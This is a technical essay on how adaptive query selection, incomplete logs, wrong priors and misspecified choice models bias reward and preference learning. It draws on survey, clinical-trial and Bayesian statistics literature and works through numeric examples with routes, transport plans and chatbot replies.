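P(q₂ | θ) = Σ s(q₁) P(a₁ | q₁, θ) s(q₂ | q₁, a₁),

where the sum runs over all possible first queries and answers. The selection rule still doesn't contain θ, but the missing answer does. This term therefore varies with θ and no longer cancels. It is also hard to compute, because it requires considering every first round that could have led to the second query.

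In the coffee example, suppose the learner first asks about the original pair of routes, and asks about the starker pair only if the person picks A. The person picks A and then B, but the first answer is missing from the log. From the second answer alone, the learner would give the speed reward a probability of 1.8%. But the learner asked about the starker pair only because the person had first picked A, which is much more likely under the speed reward (88%) than under the distance reward (27%). The correct probability is 5.7%, about three times as high.

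If the learner had fixed both queries in advance, losing the first answer would only have left it with less information. With adaptive selection, the second query is evidence about the lost answer, and an analyst who ignores this gets the wrong posterior.

Danaf and colleagues tested the effect by simulating 10,000 people who each saw 16 menus. Each menu offered three monthly transport plans, with different prices and combinations of public transport, bike sharing and taxi-style trips, plus the option of buying nothing. The first two menus were random. For each later one, the system drew ten plans and showed the three it expected the person to like best. They then fitted a hierarchical model of the correct form to different parts of the history. In dollars a month, it gave these estimates:

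| Menus used | Average value of public transport access | Average value of having any plan, apart from its features | Standard deviation of that value across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True values** | $100 | −$50 | $100 |
| 1 and 2 | $94 | −$50 | $107 |
| 1 to 16 | $99 | −$51 | $101 |
| 3 only | $191 | $99 | $714 |
| 3 and 4 | $133 | −$19 | $276 |
| 3 to 8 | $104 | −$26 | $133 |
| 3 to 16 | $100 | −$42 | $110 |

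With the full history, the estimates are close to the truth at every length. Without the first two menus, the model at first almost doubles the value of public transport access, because it treats the plans as randomly assigned when the system had already matched them to each person's apparent tastes.

The errors shrink as later menus accumulate, because those menus depend partly on choices that the model does include. The estimate of the average value of public transport access recovers completely, but after fourteen menus the estimated value of having a plan is still about four standard errors from the truth. Danaf and colleagues warn that they have no proof that the bias always shrinks like this.

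They also repeated the simulation with a rule that recommended the plans most similar to the person's previous choice. With the full history, the results were again accurate. With only the third menu, the estimated value of having a plan was −$137, compared with +$99 under the other rule, so the selection rule determined even the direction of the error.

An analyst must therefore keep every answer that influenced any query still in the log. Danaf and colleagues give the example of a survey that alternates between urban and suburban trips. If answers about one kind of trip influenced questions about the other, the analyst cannot split the data and fit two separate models. Similarly, a team that learns separate rewards for a chatbot's code and its letters cannot drop the answers about letters if the learner used them to pick queries about code.

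Discarding answers because of their content can bias the estimated reward even with fixed queries. Suppose a team asks each comparison twice and deletes both answers if they disagree, on the theory that the person wasn't paying attention. If A's reward is higher by 1 and β = 1, a person picks A 73% of the time. Among the pairs of answers that agree, 88% are for A. A learner that treats the remaining answers as the whole record will estimate the difference in reward as 2, twice its true value.

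### Information that never reaches the log

A selection rule can also use information about the person that the learner doesn't have. Suppose an app uses people's calendars to decide which comparison to show first, and the reward learner receives only the query and the answer. The app shows the original pair of coffee routes to 80% of the people with the speed reward and 20% of those with the distance reward. If someone who sees this pair picks B, the learner's usual calculation gives the speed reward a probability of 14%. The correct probability is 39%, because most people who see the pair have the speed reward.

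If the learner knew the 80% and 20% figures, it could correct for this by including them in the likelihood alongside the probability of the answer. It could also take the calendar into account directly. The selection rule cancels again if the record contains everything the app used and the prior reflects what a busy calendar implies about someone's reward.

This problem can arise without anyone deliberately steering the queries. Danaf and colleagues assume that the pool of available options does not depend on the person's preferences, and they note that this often fails. A transport survey can't offer car trips to someone without a driving licence, but whether people get a licence depends partly on how much they like cars. A chatbot that draws its comparison queries from a user's past conversations has the same problem. A user who asks for many short summaries will see many comparisons between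 short summaries, so the pool contains information about their taste for brevity before they answer anything.

### People who react to the questions

The factorisation assumes that people respond only to the question itself, but they may also respond to being asked it. If a robot shows someone the same two routes again, they may assume that their first answer was a mistake and switch. A learner that treats the two answers as independent would take the switch as evidence that the routes are almost equally good.

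A subtler example comes from the conjoint literature, where Paul Green and two colleagues hypothesized in 1991 that people try to use the full range of a numerical scale. Under utility balance, every pair is a close call and most honest answers would lie near the middle, so a person with this habit exaggerates. Hauser and Toubia point out that this exaggeration would add to the bias they found. Their simulations did not include it, but it could have contributed to the larger differences in their field data.

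People can also answer strategically. Some adaptive surveys raise the price each time a person says they would buy. Someone who notices this pattern and expects the results to affect real prices has a reason to say no early. Daviet (2019), in *Sequential Optimal Inference (SOI)*, acknowledges that respondents could manipulate his adaptive method and suggests a different incentive scheme as a remedy.

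In cases like these, s(qₜ | hₜ₋₁) still cancels as a factor, but the selection rule affects the likelihood through the choice model, because the probability of an answer depends on what the person believes about the rule. To use such answers properly, the learner would need a model of how people interpret its questions. It may be easier to give people less to interpret, for example by telling them that some comparisons will repeat and that a repeat does not mean they made a mistake.

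### Preferences that change during the questioning

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) adds, in *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, that an analyst can ignore a data-dependent stopping rule only if the model includes time. If the quantity of interest might change while the data come in, the model has to allow for that.

Suppose that people choose the scenic route with probability 0.8 in the morning and 0.4 in the afternoon, when they are in more of a hurry. A robot asks 100 people in the morning, and asks again in the afternoon only if they chose the direct route. On average, 80 people choose the scenic route in the morning, and 8 of the 20 asked again choose it in the afternoon. The robot then has 88 scenic choices in 120 answers, or 73%. Asking everyone twice would have given 120 in 200, or 60%.

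A model with a single constant probability estimates 73% from one record and 60% from the other, so the selection rule has changed the conclusion. If the probability really were constant at 0.6, both plans would give 60%. A model with separate probabilities for morning and afternoon also solves the problem, because it estimates 80% and 40% under either plan. Gelman returned to the subject in 2018 and described the condition as a matter of model misspecification. The likelihood principle still holds, but the analyst is applying it to the wrong model.

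Fatigue is a particular problem for adaptive reward learners because their queries tend to move from stark trade-offs to close calls. If people get tired, their least reliable answers will be about close calls. A learner that assumes a constant β cannot distinguish inconsistency caused by nearly equal options from inconsistency caused by fatigue. Repeating some stark comparisons near the end would help separate the two.

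Survey researchers can test for fatigue. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) includes a test of whether people answer the same way however many profiles they have already evaluated. For adaptive surveys, Danaf and colleagues suggest letting the parameter for choice consistency depend on the question number. In reward learning, this would mean estimating how β changes over a session.

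### Learning from many people at once

A service with many users would normally learn a population model and use it as the prior for each new person. It can then ask each new person fewer questions, but the conditions on the record apply to everyone whose answers went into the model. The model must give each person their own θ, because sharing one θ leads to the error in which the handle and the pocket both came out at 1. It must also use each person's full history.

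This second requirement conflicts with ordinary data management. A company might keep only the last month of comparisons to save storage or computing time. For long-standing users, the log would then begin with queries that the system chose using answers since deleted, as in the simulation without the first two menus. Errors in a population model fitted to this log would carry over into the prior for new users, even if the service recorded every answer those users gave.

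Danaf and colleagues suggest fitting the population model to a subset of people and keeping each person's entire history. With the same storage, a company could keep all the answers from a tenth of its users instead of the latest tenth of everyone's answers. It should choose these users at random, because keeping only those who had stayed with the service longest would probably overrepresent people whose preferences the system had served well.

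## When the prior is wrong or the reward model has very many parameters

The prior can be wrong even when the record is complete and the choice model is correct. The selection rule still cancels from the posterior, but the learner's errors may no longer average out over people. The effect of a wrong prior usually fades as answers accumulate if the reward model has few parameters, but with very many it can persist however much data the learner collects.

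### Why a wrong prior costs more when stopping depends on the data

Suppose a person's liking for a scenic route, θ, comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A robot asks the person to rate the route n times, and each rating is θ plus an independent error with mean 0 and variance 1. The designer doesn't know how much people vary, so the robot uses a flat prior and estimates θ as the average rating, x̄. The correct posterior mean is x̄ × n/(n + 1), so the flat prior causes an error of x̄/(n + 1).

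If the robot asks everyone once, the positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose instead that it stops after a positive rating but asks a second time after a negative one. Every negative average x̄ then comes from two ratings and has an error of x̄/3, while most positive averages come from one rating and have an error of x̄/2. The errors no longer cancel, and the estimates average 0.14 instead of 0. With the correct prior, they would average 0 under either plan.

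For a given record, the flat prior leads to the same error whatever the stopping rule. But the stopping rule changes how often each record occurs, so errors that average out under a fixed plan may not do so under an adaptive one.

Intervals have the same problem. The robot's 95% interval after one rating is x̄ ± 1.96, and with a fixed plan it contains θ for 95% of people even though the prior is wrong. That 95% is an average over all ratings. The interval's chance of containing θ is 99% after a rating of 0 but 74% after a rating of 3. A robot that stops after a rating beyond ±1.96, and otherwise asks once more, keeps the intervals least likely to contain θ. Its coverage, the share of intervals that contain θ, falls to about 94%. If people differed less from one another, coverage would fall further, towards 92% with up to two ratings and towards 86% with up to five.

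In 1984, Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin computed 95% intervals from a flat prior when the correct prior was normal. Coverage was further from 95% when stopping depended on the data than when it did not, and this effect was stronger when the correct prior was narrower.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Repeated Bayesian Interim Analysis Consequence-Free?*, put numbers on it for drug trials. In one set of simulations, up to 100 patients received a treatment, and the true response rates varied from trial to trial around an average of 50%. The trial stopped after 40 or 70 patients if the posterior probability that the response rate exceeded 60% was above 0.689. They ran 50,000 trials for each prior:

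| Prior used in the analysis | Coverage, no early stopping | Coverage, early stopping | Average error, no early stopping (percentage points) | Average error, early stopping (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vague | 94.8% | 94.4% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Centred on 50%, too narrow | 82.2% | 79.8% | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Centred on 60%, too narrow | 79.3% | 77.7% | +2.3 | +1.9 |
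| Centred on 70%, too narrow | 71.3% | 69.2% | +4.6 | +5.1 |

Most of the loss of coverage comes from the prior. An overconfident prior lowered coverage by 13 to 24 points, and early stopping lowered it by at most another 2.4. With a vague prior, early stopping lowered coverage by less than half a point. Early stopping reduced the average error in the fourth row, so it does not always make the results of a bad prior worse.

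Even with the correct prior, early stopping can make positive conclusions wrong more often while the posterior stays calibrated. In one result, the share of wrong conclusions among trials that found the treatment better than the control's 60% response rate rose from 4.6% to 9.5% with early stopping. A trial that stops as soon as the probability passes 0.689 may have a posterior risk of error of almost 31%, whereas trials that run to the end often finish well above the threshold. Similarly, a reward learner that stops asking once it is 95% sure will be wrong more often than one that is at least 95% sure after a fixed number of questions, but its posterior will correctly reflect the higher risk.

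### How quickly a prior error fades

The prior centred on 70% counts as much as 30 imaginary patients, 21 of whom responded. If half of the real patients respond, the estimate is 54.6% after 100 patients, 50.6% after 1,000 and 50.1% after 10,000. The general result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012) cite in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*. In smooth models with few parameters, all priors with a continuous, positive density lead to nearly the same posterior once there is enough data.

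An adaptive reward learner also has to keep asking about whatever its prior has wrong. A learner that chooses queries by expected information gain can fail to do this, because it computes the gain from the same prior. Suppose a robot's prior for the weight on speed has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its prior for the weight on noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The user is indifferent to speed and has a noise weight of 2. If each query varies one feature by one unit, the robot will ask about speed until it is as sure about speed as it already is about noise. With β = 1, that takes about 400 questions. If it had alternated between the two features, its estimate of the noise weight would have risen from 0 to about 0.5 by then. The adaptive rule still corrects the prior error eventually, but it doesn't start until after those 400 questions.

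### The Robins–Ritov problem

In 1997, James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov described a problem in which more data need not help a Bayesian at all. Ritov and three co-authors later illustrated it with a university that surveys its students. The university uses everything it knows about a student, a long list of facts x, to set the probability g(x) of including that student in the survey. A statistician wants to know what share of all students are firstborn. The statistician knows g(x) for every student but doesn't know β(x), the probability that a student with record x is firstborn. (This β is a function and has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.)

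A simple estimate, named after Horvitz and Thompson, counts each firstborn student in the survey as 1/g(x) students and divides the total by the number of students at the university. For example, a yes from a student who had a one in four chance of inclusion counts as four. The estimate is right on average whatever β is, because a student's expected contribution is g(x) × β(x) × 1/g(x) = β(x). It also converges on the truth as the number of students grows, provided g(x) never gets too close to zero.

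The likelihood has a factor of β(x) for each surveyed student who answers yes and 1 − β(x) for each who answers no. It also has a factor of g(x) for each student the university included and 1 − g(x) for each student it left out, but these factors don't contain β, so they cancel. If the prior for β doesn't depend on g either, the posterior for β is the same whether or not the statistician knows g.

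However, without g the problem may have no solution. Ritov and colleagues prove this with two possible worlds that look identical. They divide the population into tiny cells of similar students, so many that the sample almost never has two students from one cell. Half of each cell has an inclusion probability of ¾ and the other half ¼, in no predictable pattern. In the first world, every student has a 62.5% chance of being firstborn. In the second, a student's chance of being firstborn happens to equal their chance of inclusion. For 1,600 students, the expected results are:

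| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Firstborn among the 600 surveyed with g = ¾ | 375 | 450 |
| Firstborn among the 200 surveyed with g = ¼ | 125 | 50 |
| Share among all 800 surveyed | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Horvitz–Thompson estimate | 62.5% | 50% |
| True share among all 1,600 | 62.5% | 50% |

Anyone who knows g can tell the worlds apart by grouping the surveyed students by inclusion probability. But a Bayesian whose prior treats β as unrelated to g has no reason to group them this way. If students with similar records have similar rates under the prior, the posterior settles near 62.5% in both worlds. If each record has its own unrelated rate, the survey provides almost no information about the other students, so the estimate for them stays near the prior mean. A larger sample doesn't help if the number of cells grows with it, since each new student adds a new unknown.

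Neither outcome contradicts the cancellation. That prior makes the second world so improbable that the Bayesian can disregard it, and the posterior follows correctly from the prior. The failure also requires a very irregular β. If a few parameters describe β well, the Bayesian estimate converges on the truth and is more accurate than the weighted estimate.

### Can unrelated quantities line up by accident?

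Stefan Harmeling and Marc Toussaint replied in 2007 that the bad case is rare. If β and g are drawn independently, one is very unlikely to be high wherever the other is.

Ritov and colleagues answer that independent quantities can easily be correlated in the one realisation we observe. For example, two independent random walks tend to drift, and the correlation between their paths can be almost anything from −1 to 1, even when the walks are long. The same can happen with any two quantities that vary gradually over the same space.

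They tested this with two unrelated images from a software package, one of a fluid jet and one of a human spine. The brightness of each pixel in the jet image was an unknown parameter. They took noisy measurements of every pixel, and the number of measurements depended on the brightness of the spine image at the same place. The Bayesian analysis used a prior with the correct mean and variance, and treated the pixels as independent. Its estimate of the total brightness had a typical error of 0.05, compared with 0.009 for an estimate that used no prior. When every pixel was measured the same number of times, the errors were almost equal, at 0.0071 and 0.0072.

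A simpler example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose half of a large set of options have value 1 and the other half −1, each measurement has error variance 1, and the prior for each option is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If the learner measures every option five times, it shrinks all its estimates towards zero by the same proportion, and their average is correctly 0. If it measures the good options nine times and the bad ones once, its estimates average 0.9 for the good options and −0.5 for the bad ones, so the overall average is 0.2.

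Adding more options, each measured in the same way, leaves the bias at 0.2 while random error shrinks, so the learner becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer. Measuring each option a hundred times as often reduces the bias to 0.004. The effect of an error in the prior therefore fades when the data grow faster than the number of unknowns, but can persist when both grow at the same rate.

A Bayesian might also appeal to a theorem in the same paper. If some estimator works uniformly well, then the Bayesian estimator also works on a set of parameter values with prior probability 1. But in high dimensions, a prior that looks vague can rule out many possibilities. For one ordinary prior on k parameters, Ritov and colleagues calculated the probability that the values would have somewhat lighter tails than a normal distribution. It was 82% for k = 5, 27% for k = 50 and 0.25% for k = 500. Few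 people who chose this prior for convenience would mean to express near-certainty about the tails.

### Ignorability as a belief about selection bias

*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) makes the objection in Bayesian terms. One of Rubin's conditions for ignoring selection is that the parameters of the answers and those of the selection process must be independent under the prior. This condition implies a belief about selection bias, the difference between the average among observed people and the average among everyone, so it isn't a neutral assumption. In the second world above, that difference is 12.5 percentage points.

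In a linear model with P covariates, one set of weights predicts the answers and another predicts selection. The selection bias depends on how closely the directions of these two sets of weights agree. If the weights have independent normal priors and the covariates have no special structure, the two directions are almost certainly nearly perpendicular when P is large. The cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of about 1/√P, which is 0.5 for four covariates, 0.1 for a hundred and 0.016 for a language model's 4,096 features. Recording 10,000 facts about each person instead of 100 therefore makes the prior on the selection bias ten times narrower around zero. As Linero points out, the definition of selection bias doesn't involve the covariates, so measuring more of them shouldn't change one's beliefs about it.

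The problem is worse for some flexible models. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, and its kernel specifies how similar the function's values should be at nearby points. With the common Gaussian kernel and under mild conditions, the prior variance of the selection bias falls exponentially as the number of covariates grows. Priors that expect only a few covariates to matter have a similar problem, because two short lists chosen independently from a thousand covariates will probably not overlap.

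The data don't reliably correct this belief either. In one simulation, Linero estimated the effect of an exposure, such as a drug dose, from 200 people with 1,000 covariates each. With moderate selection bias, the standard prior's 95% intervals contained the true effect 12% of the time, and with strong selection bias they practically never did. In another experiment, a standard Gaussian process worked well with five covariates but failed with twenty.

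### Priors that use the selection probabilities

The obvious Bayesian response is to give up prior independence. Linero first estimates how the covariates predict the exposure, then adds this prediction to the outcome model as one more covariate, with its own coefficient. A single coefficient is easy to estimate, so the model can learn from the data whether selection and outcome are related. In the simulation with 1,000 covariates, this prior's intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time in every setting. When there was no selection bias, its typical error was 0.11, compared with 0.08 for the standard prior, a small increase given that the new prior protects against complete failure.

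Ritov and colleagues also construct a prior from the inclusion probabilities, and it nearly reproduces the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. But they designed it for one question, and the same posterior gives wrong answers to others, such as the average among students with a high chance of inclusion. They also doubt that such a prior expresses anyone's beliefs. A statistician who has settled on a view about which students are firstborn has no obvious reason to revise it after learning how the university chose its sample.

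Linero's argument seems stronger on this last point. Assuming independence is close to admitting ignorance when there are a few parameters, but with thousands it amounts to near-certainty that selection and answers are unrelated. A statistician who doesn't know whether they are related shouldn't assume independence by default.

### What carries over to reward models

These papers are about missing data and causal effects. None of them covers preference queries or neural networks trained on human choices, so their relevance to reward learning depends on how similar it is to the problems they cover.

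The match is close when a company wants to know how often people would prefer a new chatbot's replies to the old one's across all the prompts it receives. Each comparison corresponds to a student, and people label only a random subset, chosen with known probabilities. If those probabilities come from an older reward model, they contain information about what people like. A new model whose prior doesn't account for them could fit the labelled comparisons well and still get the overall rate wrong. One counterpart to Linero's remedy would be to give the new model the selection probability as an input.

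The match is weaker for a learner that always asks the single query with the highest expected information gain. Every other query then has probability zero, so there are no usable weights and no simple estimate that succeeds where the Bayesian one fails. Such a learner's choice of queries adds no evidence to its record, so there is also no informational reason for the prior to depend on selection. The uneven shrinkage remains, because a learner that asks more often about options that look good will pull its estimates for the other options further towards the prior, as in the example with nine measurements and one.

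How much errors matter also depends on what the reward is used for. In another test with the two images, the Bayesian estimate of the noisy picture had a mean squared error about 65% lower than the raw measurements. But for one weighted sum over all the pixels, its typical error was 19.0, compared with 1.04 for the raw measurements. Small errors that are harmless individually can add up in a total. A robot choosing the better of two routes can tolerate such errors as long as they don't reverse the order, but they are a greater risk for a team that uses a reward model to estimate the average quality of a chatbot's replies.

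Whether a reward model has too many parameters depends on how many answers it learns from and how its features vary, as well as on the number of parameters. The coffee robot has only two weights, so enough answers will correct its prior. A linear reward on 4,096 features, learned from 20,000 comparisons, has one weight for about every five answers, which is closer to the cases Linero analyses. But he also finds that the problem is milder when the covariates mostly vary along a few underlying dimensions, because the prior then behaves as if there were only that many covariates. Even so, in his test with 200 covariates scattered around a single curve, the standard Gaussian process still failed and was overconfident. A language model's features are probably far from independent, which should help, but these results don't establish whether it helps enough.

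## When the choice model is wrong, the answer depends on the questions

If a reward has only a few weights, enough answers will outweigh a wrong prior but not a wrong choice model, because each new answer multiplies the posterior by another wrong likelihood. The learner can still become certain about the reward, but its conclusion depends on which questions it asked.

A model is misspecified if no parameter value that the prior allows gives the true answer probabilities. A wrong rationality parameter β doesn't always make the model misspecified, because the learner can rescale the weights θ to compensate. It does so only when something restricts the size of θ, such as a short list of candidate rewards.

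The weights can't compensate for other errors. People answer some questions without paying attention, and they find some pairs easier to compare than others. The learner may also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw a cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like paying more for fewer peanuts. Comparison questions largely avoid this error because they show the person both options.

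### Where the posterior goes

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a model's probabilities match the true ones. If a person picks A with probability p and the model predicts probability s, it is

D(p, s) = p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s)).

The divergence is zero if the prediction is correct and positive otherwise. For p = 0.6, it is 0.02 for a prediction of 50% and 0.44 for a prediction of 93%.

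Now suppose the learner has asked n questions, and a share w(q) of them were query q. With enough answers, the person will have picked A in about a fraction p(q) of the times it asked q. Putting these fractions into the product formula gives

L(θ) ≈ C × exp(−n K(θ)), where K(θ) = Σ w(q) D(p(q), s(q, θ)).

C doesn't depend on θ, so it cancels from the posterior. K(θ) is the model's divergence from the truth, averaged over the queries asked. If K is 0.01 smaller for one candidate than for another, 1,000 answers multiply the posterior odds in favor of the first by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The posterior therefore concentrates on the value of θ that minimizes K, which is the best-fitting parameter.

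Robert Berk proved a result of this kind in 1966 for independent observations, and Halbert White showed in 1982 that the same divergence determines where maximum-likelihood estimates converge. An adaptive learner's queries are not independent, and their shares might never settle. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) extends the result to this case. It considers an agent who chooses repeatedly from a finite set of actions, here the queries, using any rule based on its current beliefs. With probability 1, the posterior eventually concentrates on parameters whose K is close to the minimum for the shares of queries asked so far. Adaptive selection doesn't distort the averages because the learner picks each query before it sees the answer, so its choice can't depend on the chance variation in that answer.

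If the model is correct, the true θ makes every divergence zero, so changing the shares of the queries can't move the minimum. If the model is wrong, reducing the error on one query can increase it on another, and the shares determine the compromise. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, illustrate this with data from the curve y = x². Sampling a narrow range of x does no harm if the learner knows the curve's shape, but it changes the slope if the learner fits a straight line through the origin. The best slope is 0.75 if x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, but 0.375 if the learner samples only from 0 to 0.5.

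Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, for the Bradley–Terry model, the usual training objective equals this weighted divergence plus a constant, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A language-model developer who trains a reward model by maximum likelihood therefore faces the same problem as a Bayesian.

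The selection rule still cancels from the posterior, so two learners with identical logs reach the same conclusions. But different selection rules normally produce logs with different proportions of each query, and when the choice model is wrong, learners can infer different rewards from those logs, however long the logs get.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how far the best-fitting reward can be from the true one when the learner uses demonstrations. It shows that the inferred reward can be very wrong even when the human's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model. In the example used to prove this, the human departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which Hong et al. consider unlikely in practice. But they also prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant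 times the divergence between human and model, averaged over the situations the human visited. This bound requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, for both the human and the model. Someone who sometimes answers at random breaks that condition, because their chance of a wrong answer levels off instead of continuing to fall.

### Three routes that no reward can describe

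Suppose a navigation system compares three routes. Route A follows the coast, route B is a motorway, and route C is the same motorway with a small toll. People choose A over B with probability 0.6, and A over C with the same probability, because the toll hardly affects their choice between the coast and the motorway. But they choose B over C with probability 0.9, because those routes differ only in the toll.

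A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so these preferences are not circular, but no Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce them. In that model the odds multiply, so odds of 1.5 for A over B and 9 for B over C imply odds of 13.5 for A over C, a probability of 93% instead of 60%. The model also satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which here means that people must choose A over C at least as often as they choose B over C. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that real choices can even be systematically circular when different aspects of the options dominate different comparisons.

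Calculus gives the best fit. For a single query, the average log-likelihood is p ln s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), where s = σ(z) and z is the difference in reward. Its derivative with respect to z is

p(1 − s) − (1 − p)s = p − s.

This is the residual, the true probability minus the predicted one. Raising the reward of option i raises z in every comparison that includes i, so at the best fit

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (pᵢⱼ − σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = 0 for every option i.

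Here wᵢⱼ is the share of queries that compare i with j. The residuals, weighted by how often the learner asks each query, sum to zero for every option. In other words, the fitted model predicts the correct total number of wins for each route but can be wrong about every individual pair. (If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each residual is also multiplied by the difference in features, and there is one such equation for each feature.)

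If the learner asks about each pair equally often, then in every three questions A wins 1.2 times on average, B wins 1.3 times and C wins 0.5 times. The model ranks B first because B has the most wins, and it predicts that people will choose A over B only 46% of the time.

Now suppose the learner asks about A and B k times as often as about each other pair. At the point where A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts 50% for A over B, which leaves a residual of 0.1. It also has to predict the same probability s for both routes against C. For B, the condition gives 0.1k = 0.9 − s, and for A it gives 0.1k = s − 0.6. So s = 0.75 and k = 1.5. Above that ratio, A comes first:

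| Questions about A and B for each question about another pair | Predicted A over B | Predicted B over C | Predicted A over C | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 76% | 74% | −0.15 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 3 | 54% | 73% | 77% | +0.18 |
| 10 | 58% | 72% | 78% | +0.33 |
| **True probabilities** | 60% | 90% | 60% | |

A Bayesian learner with the wrong choice model can become very sure of either ranking of A and B, depending on which questions it asks. Suppose its prior allows only two candidates, with rewards for A, B and C of (1.2, 1.0, 0) or (1.0, 1.2, 0), at even odds. In both cases below, it asks the same people 900 questions and applies Bayes' rule correctly, and the answer frequencies exactly match those people's true choice probabilities. With 300 questions about each pair, the posterior odds are about 400 to 1 that B is better than A. With 540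 questions about A and B and 180 about each other pair, they are about 49,000 to 1 that A is better than B.

### Which learners cross the line

A learner that always asks about the pair whose answer it finds hardest to predict will switch from ranking B above A to ranking A above B. Suppose it starts with 100 questions about each pair. The fitted model then gives A a 46% chance against B, which is much closer to even than its other predictions, so the learner asks about A and B again. After about 50 more of these questions the two routes are level, and then A moves ahead. The learner never asks about C again, because A against B always remains the hardest pair to predict. Its prediction for that pair approaches the true 60%, while its predictions for B against C and A against C approach 71% and 79%.

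A learner designed only to find the best route would do the same thing for a different reason. It would soon rule out C and ask its remaining questions about the two leaders.

However, a preference for close calls doesn't always change the ranking. Expected information gain also depends on how uncertain the learner still is about the difference in reward, and that uncertainty shrinks with every question about the same pair. Late in learning, a learner that chooses questions for information about all three rewards would settle at about 38% of its questions on A and B, 30% on B and C, and 32% on A and C. With about 1.25 times as many questions on A and B as on either other pair, B's lead would shrink from 0.15 to 0.06, but B would stay first.

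### Which ranking is right

People disagree about whether A or B should come first. A majority prefers A to either rival, but against a rival picked at random, B wins 65% of the time and A wins 60%. A system that recommends one route when all three are open therefore has good reason to choose A. But if its scores are meant to predict how each route does against a random alternative, B should score higher.

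Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue for dropping the reward in work on language models. They train a model to predict which of two replies people will prefer. They then look for a policy (a rule for choosing replies) that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three routes, that policy would always choose A.

Munos and colleagues give an example with three replies and three kinds of people. One kind prefers reply 2 to reply 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and another prefers 3 to 2, and each is indifferent between the other pairs. If the people who prefer 2 to 1 are slightly rarer than the other kinds, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks reply 1 highest, and a system that maximises the reward gives only that reply. If they are slightly more common, the system gives only reply 2. The policy that Munos and colleagues favour gives each reply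 about a third of the time in both cases, which they consider more faithful to the diversity of preferences. One could object that a random mixture doesn't match replies to people, so someone who prefers 2 to 1 will still get reply 1 about a third of the time.

Munos and colleagues also point out that a reward model depends on the policy that wrote the replies in its training data, whereas a model of pairs essentially doesn't. This advantage comes from flexibility. A model that can assign any probability to any pair is not misspecified by any of the three routes, so it doesn't have to fit some pairs worse to fit others better. A pair model with too few parameters would have the same problem as the reward model.

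A developer can also collect data that Bradley–Terry rewards describe exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such rewards exist whenever the data-generating process draws the winner and loser of each comparison independently. For example, one system can write good replies and another bad ones. The reward of a reply is then the logarithm of the ratio of the first system's probability of writing it to the second's. This makes the model correct, but the rewards describe the two systems, and reflect what people want only as far as those systems do.

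### A person who sometimes flips a coin

A wrong model can also distort the size of a weight without changing any ranking. Suppose speed is the only feature and a person's true weight on it is 2. They answer according to the Bradley–Terry model 90% of the time, but 10% of the time their attention lapses and they flip a coin. If one route is faster by a gap g, they choose it with probability

p(g) = 0.05 + 0.9 σ(2g).

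The learner's model has no lapses. It predicts σ(θg), which approaches 100% as the gap grows, while the true probability never exceeds 95%. No weight fits every gap. If all the queries have the same gap, the residual condition requires σ(θg) = p(g), so the best-fitting weight is the log-odds of p(g) divided by g:

| Gap in speed | Chance of choosing the faster route | Best-fitting weight |
|---|---|---|
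| 0.25 | 61.0% | 1.79 |
| 1 | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 1.63 | 91.7% | 1.47 |
| 2 | 93.4% | 1.32 |
| 3 | 94.8% | 0.97 |
| 6 | 95.0% | 0.49 |

With a gap of 0.25, lapses hardly matter, because they only reduce the chance of choosing the faster route from 62.2% to 61.0%. With a gap of 3, someone with a weight of 2 would choose the slower route 0.25% of the time without lapses, but 5.2% of the time with them. The learner can explain these mistakes only by concluding that the person doesn't care much about speed.

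An adaptive learner chooses the gap g. Late in learning, the information an answer provides about θ is proportional to g² s(1 − s), where s = σ(θg) is the predicted probability that the person chooses the faster route. A larger gap makes the weight matter more but also makes the answer more predictable. The information is greatest when θg is about 2.4 and s is 91.7%, so a learner with estimate θ asks about a gap of about 2.4/θ.

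A learner whose estimate starts at the true weight of 2 asks about a gap of 1.2, and the answers fit a weight of 1.62. At an estimate of 1.62, it would ask about a gap of 1.48, and the answers would fit 1.53. A learner that starts at 1 asks about a gap of 2.4, and the answers fit 1.17, so its estimate rises. The estimates actually change more slowly than this, because earlier answers stay in the log. Both learners end up near 1.47. At that estimate they ask about a gap of 1.63, and the answers fit the same weight, so the estimate stops changing.

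At that point the log contains no sign of a problem. For the questions the learner keeps asking, the model predicts that the person will choose the faster route 91.7% of the time, and the person does. The error would appear only in questions the learner has stopped asking. With a gap of 3, for instance, the model predicts 98.8%, but the true figure is 94.8%.

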